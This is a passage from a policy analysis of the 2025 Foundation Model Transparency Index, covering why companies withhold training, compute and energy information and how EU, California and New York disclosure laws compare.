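Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the rest, and most of that lead remains when IBM is excluded. A company can include unpublished information in its report, while the researchers can only find what is already public. This matters most for the upstream indicators. On 59% of them, only companies that had written their own reports got the point, compared with 17% of the model indicators and 22% of the downstream ones.

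But companies that agree to write a report may also be more open to begin with. To test this, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators for which the evidence has to be public anyway, such as open weights and terms of use. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of the six points, and the others averaged 3.5. Every company got two of the six, so the gap is proportionally larger on the remaining four, where the averages were 2.6 and 1.5. This suggests that the companies that wrote reports were already more open, although four indicators are very few to base a conclusion on.

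The type of business matters too. IBM, Writer, AI21 and Amazon sell their models mainly to other businesses, and all four wrote their own reports. The other three companies that wrote reports (Google, Meta and OpenAI) averaged 36, only 11 points more than the six that didn't. So the 29-point gap greatly overstates what a typical company would gain by filling in the questionnaire.

Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers have more use for this information. A company that builds a product on another company's model takes on some of its risks, and may want to know whether the training data was pirated. IBM advertises Granite on these grounds. The explanation seems plausible for the top three, but Amazon has the same kind of customers and scored 39, slightly less than Google.

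In 2023, open developers led mostly because they disclosed more about data and computation. By 2025, releasing a model's weights was a weak predictor of whether its developer would disclose other information. Open-weight developers led by 15 points, but by only four without IBM. IBM and AI21 averaged 80.5, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, whose open models are much better known, averaged just under 30. Anyone can download and test DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek got no points for usage data, impact or monitoring after release.

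The lead of the companies that signed the EU Code of Practice falls from 11 points to four. The Code is very unlikely to have caused this lead, since it came out partway through scoring. The signatories include xAI, which signed only part of the Code, and Mistral, which signed all of it and scored 18. Mistral is the only company in the index based in the European Union.

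## Disclosure laws and the arguments for withholding information

Companies left many of the 2025 questions unanswered without saying why. When the index team asked OpenAI for the sources of its licensed data, it wrote only "Not disclosed", according to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*. Amazon said for 33 of the 100 indicators that it doesn't publish the information. The index team wrote Anthropic's report, and Anthropic's comments on it gave the same stock sentence about competitive advantage and intellectual property for 27 indicators. Google gave more detailed arguments for withholding information in its answers, which are in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*.

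### Google's reasons and the replies

Google's argument for withholding the amount of computation behind Gemini 2.5 is about combinations. If it published that figure along with the number of parameters, the architecture and a summary of the data, competitors might work out its approach and attackers might reverse-engineer the model. There is something in the first half of this. A common rule of thumb for language models is:

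C ≈ 6ND

C is the number of operations in training, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. Anyone who knows two of these numbers can estimate the third. A rival that knew how Google balances model size against data could skip some expensive experiments. This is a reason to withhold one or two of the numbers, but Google published none of them. It is also unclear from this argument how an attacker would use a figure rounded to one significant digit.

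Google's main worry about disclosing its training data is poisoning, in which an attacker plants material where a developer is likely to collect it, hoping to change how a later model behaves. A list of Google's favorite sources would make this easier. The total size of the data or its mix of languages seems much less useful to an attacker, and Google gave no reason for withholding either. Poisoning also has nothing to do with wages. When asked about data workers, Google described guidelines that include paying above the local living wage, but gave no pay figures.

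Google objected that no standard method exists for measuring energy use, carbon emissions and water use, and that precise, consistent measurement isn't yet feasible. The index accepts rough estimates, however, and the team's sample answers show how to make them. A developer that used 5 × 10²⁵ operations divides by 3.74 × 10²¹ operations per megawatt-hour to get about 13,400 megawatt-hours, then multiplies by 0.375 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour to get about 5,000 tons. Two companies might choose different conversion factors, so Google's concern about comparing the results is reasonable, but the index awards the point for publishing an estimate, whether high or low. A competitor could also run the calculation backwards, from energy to computation, so for a company that keeps its compute figure secret, the objection about methods is partly an objection to revealing trade secrets.

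Wan and colleagues suspect that copyright is another reason companies withhold information. Authors and publishers are suing several developers, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case. A company that lists its data sources may give future plaintiffs evidence, and one that publishes worrying test results may find them quoted in court. This is an inference, since none of the company answers that the researchers quote mentions lawsuits, but it's plausible, and a company would have little to gain by putting this concern in writing.

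Wan and colleagues' main reply to all these reasons is that some competitors disclose the same facts. In each of the three largest upstream subdomains, at least one company got every point and at least one got none. The only companies with every point were IBM, in all three subdomains, and Writer, in compute. This makes the argument weaker than it sounds, because both had less to lose than the developers of the largest models. Meta is a better example, since it published the chip-hours for Llama 4, which outsiders can use to estimate the computation. Wan and colleagues also point out that Google and Anthropic, which cite security elsewhere, both described how they protect their model weights from theft, so they evidently thought a general account was safe even on that subject.

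### Training data under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides information among different recipients. For training data, the developer of a "general-purpose AI model", roughly the EU's term for a foundation model, has these duties:

| Recipient | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|
| AI Office (the European Commission's AI regulator) and national authorities, on request | Type and origin of the data, number of data points, how the developer obtained and selected them, and how it checked for unsuitable sources and bias |
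| Companies that build on the model | Type and origin of the data, and how the developer curated it |
| The public | A summary of the training content, on an official template |

Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk", but they must still publish a summary of their training content. Regulators can also get figures on computation and energy, which companies rarely publish. The voluntary Code of Practice only encourages signatories to consider publishing what they document. Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025) explains that the template for the summary is mandatory, though the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes it as a "common minimal baseline".

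The duty to publish a summary began on August 2, 2025. A developer must publish by the day it puts the model on the EU market, according to Slaughter and May's *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training*. Models already on the market before the duty began have until August 2027, and this later deadline should apply to the flagship models in the 2025 index. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to check compliance and order corrections, and the Commission can impose fines. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* notes that the AI Office won't audit the training data but can act on complaints.

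For most of the first year, several of the largest companies did very little to comply. OpenAI and Google put brief descriptions of their data in model cards, but Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that these fell far short of what the template requires. In March 2026, Tech Policy Press's *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* named OpenAI, Google and xAI as companies that still hadn't complied, and suggested that they were taking advantage of the Commission's lack of enforcement powers. Summaries then began to appear. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated July 30, three days before enforcement began and more than seven months after the model went on sale in the EU.

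On the form, OpenAI reports using more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images and more than a million hours of audio, the highest range available for each. It names Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and says that it trained on data from users of products such as ChatGPT, subject to their privacy settings. OpenAI ticked "Other", rather than "Yes" or "No", when asked whether it had licensed data commercially from rightsholders. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the form also calls for a list of the websites that supplied the most data. OpenAI gave only types of site, such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals".

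This document would probably earn a few of the index's 12 points for data acquisition, where OpenAI got one in 2025. Google got points for similar answers about its crawler and its synthetic data. The size bands would earn nothing because the index requires a figure to one significant digit, and "strong English coverage" would also earn nothing as a description of the languages.

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, tracks these summaries and grades them from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 by early December 2026, including some from nine of the 13 companies in the 2025 index:

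| Developer | 2025 index score | Model with a summary | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | None found | – | – |
| Writer | 72 | None found | – | – |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Not on the lab's lists | – | – |
| Anthropic | 46 | Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Google | 41 | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| Amazon | 39 | Nova 2 Lite | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 35 | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
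| DeepSeek | 32 | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Meta | 31 | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| Alibaba | 26 | Not on the lab's lists | – | – |
| Mistral | 18 | Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| Midjourney | 14 | Image and video models | D | D+ |
| xAI | 14 | Grok 4.5 | C | C |

The lab has found no summary from any of the index's top three, though this doesn't prove that they broke the law. The lab calls its list of 46 missing summaries preliminary, and one model on it, Palmyra X5, was already Writer's flagship in May 2025 and may not need a summary until 2027. But the list also includes several newer Granite models, and IBM, which got every index point for training data, could presumably fill in the form more easily than anyone. Summaries from xAI and Mistral, which are near the bottom of the index, got about the same grades as Google's. The law seems to have brought the most secretive companies up to a mediocre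 standard without getting the others to disclose much more. The best grades went to small open projects such as France's Pleias.

The AI Accountability Lab mostly complains that the summaries are vague. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no company named the specific websites it crawled and that most didn't say which version of Common Crawl they used. Some summaries also cover so many models that readers can't tell which data was used for which model. One from Google (2026) covers Gemini 3 models from November 2025 onward, up to Gemini 3.5 Flash. The AI Office is now investigating compliance, according to press coverage that the lab cites.

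### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The models that IBM and Writer entered in the index, which cost around $10 million or less, are far below the training threshold.

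SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model. Together these cover much of what the index measures about risk thresholds, risk tests, outside evaluators, safeguards, theft of model weights and internal oversight. The law also protects whistleblowers. But it defines "catastrophic" as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so a company can comply without testing for bias or ordinary fraud. Companies report serious safety incidents to a state office, not the public, and may redact trade secrets from what they publish. The law does not require them to disclose anything about training data, energy, data workers' pay or the number of users.

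California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on the same day and applies much more widely. Anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system released since 2022 must post a "high-level summary" of the training data, with few exceptions. The summary must include the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they contain personal information or copyrighted material. The index had a question on copyright status in its first two editions but dropped it in 2025. AB 2013 does not require developers to disclose data workers' pay or anything unrelated to data, and it sets no penalty of its own.

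xAI sued to block AB 2013 in December 2025, arguing that the law would force it to give away trade secrets and violate its right to free speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, because xAI hadn't shown that it was likely to win.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers have since amended it to follow SB 53 closely, so it has the same gaps, but it requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours instead of the 15 days SB 53 allows.

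Stanford HAI says the whole industry is secretive about four subjects: training data, computation, how people use the models and how the models affect society. The European, California and New York laws require substantial public disclosure about only one of these, training data.

### Did the index influence the laws or the companies?

Wan and colleagues write that policymakers incorporated the 2023 index into the AI Act's transparency requirements and into the Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill in the US Congress that expired without becoming law. They offer no evidence of how this happened. The European Parliament had already voted in June 2023, four months before the index's first edition, to make developers publish a summary of their copyrighted training data, so the index can't have been the origin of that rule. It may have affected later negotiations over other details. The evidence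 that the AI Act influenced the index is clearer, since the team deliberately matched its 2025 questions on data to the categories in the EU template.

The evidence on company practice is better. The 233 new disclosures of 2024 also come from the team's own count, but anyone can look up the companies' reports. It is less clear how much a ranking can achieve without a legal duty behind it. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) reports from interviews that developers often put off disclosures about their data, labor and costs unless they help sell a product or satisfy a regulator. That fits the high scores of companies that sell to businesses and the rush of EU summaries in summer 2026.

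### Public or restricted disclosure

If developers respond mainly to regulators, it matters a great deal whether they have to disclose information publicly or only to regulators. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other technology companies founded in 2016, worries that new laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favor disclosure to regulators over public disclosure. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* argues that private disclosure can't by itself create the trust and accountability that public disclosure does.

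For the report, Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports on 13 organizations. Smith (2026) writes in *Report on foundation model impacts released* that they divided four broad practices into 19 activities. Nine of the organizations are also in the 2025 index; the others are Microsoft, Cohere, Stability AI and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. Pratt and Tanjaya rated each organization's progress over the past year rather than its level of transparency, so a company could improve a lot and still disclose little.

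The leading organizations made "significant" progress in sharing information on how people use their models, and "moderate" progress in research on social effects, incident reports and user feedback. The rest made only "limited" progress on incident reports, and the web summary rates their progress on usage information as limited in one table and moderate in another. The public now knows more about what people do with AI and how it may affect jobs. Companies also report child sexual abuse material, but nobody outside them knows how common other kinds of misuse are.

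These findings partly support the argument for public disclosure. Partnership on AI says that companies that host their own models can study usage without compromising privacy, and that the results can inform public policy. It's hard to see what a company would protect by showing such aggregate figures only to officials. But the report acknowledges that companies share some security incidents privately, where appropriate, and that sharing them helps detect threats faster.

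The case for restricted disclosure builds on reasons like Google's. A regulator can receive exact figures and keep them from competitors and attackers, whereas a company writing for the public has reason to be vague. The index awards points for unverified statements, which a regulator could check by asking for the records behind them. Vetted researchers could do similar work, as they already can with data from large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. IBM gives outsiders such as auditors access to its training data.

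This is a good argument for giving regulators and researchers more than the public gets, especially on exact data sources and unfixed security flaws, but it does little to justify giving the public nothing. It also depends on regulators having the staff and the will to examine what companies give them. Confidential files are of little use to the people with the most direct interest in them. A novelist who wants to know whether OpenAI copied her book from a particular website will learn from the GPT-5.2 summary that the company crawled "document-hosting and sharing services". The AI Office could ask OpenAI for more detail, but it would have to keep any trade secrets in the answer from her.
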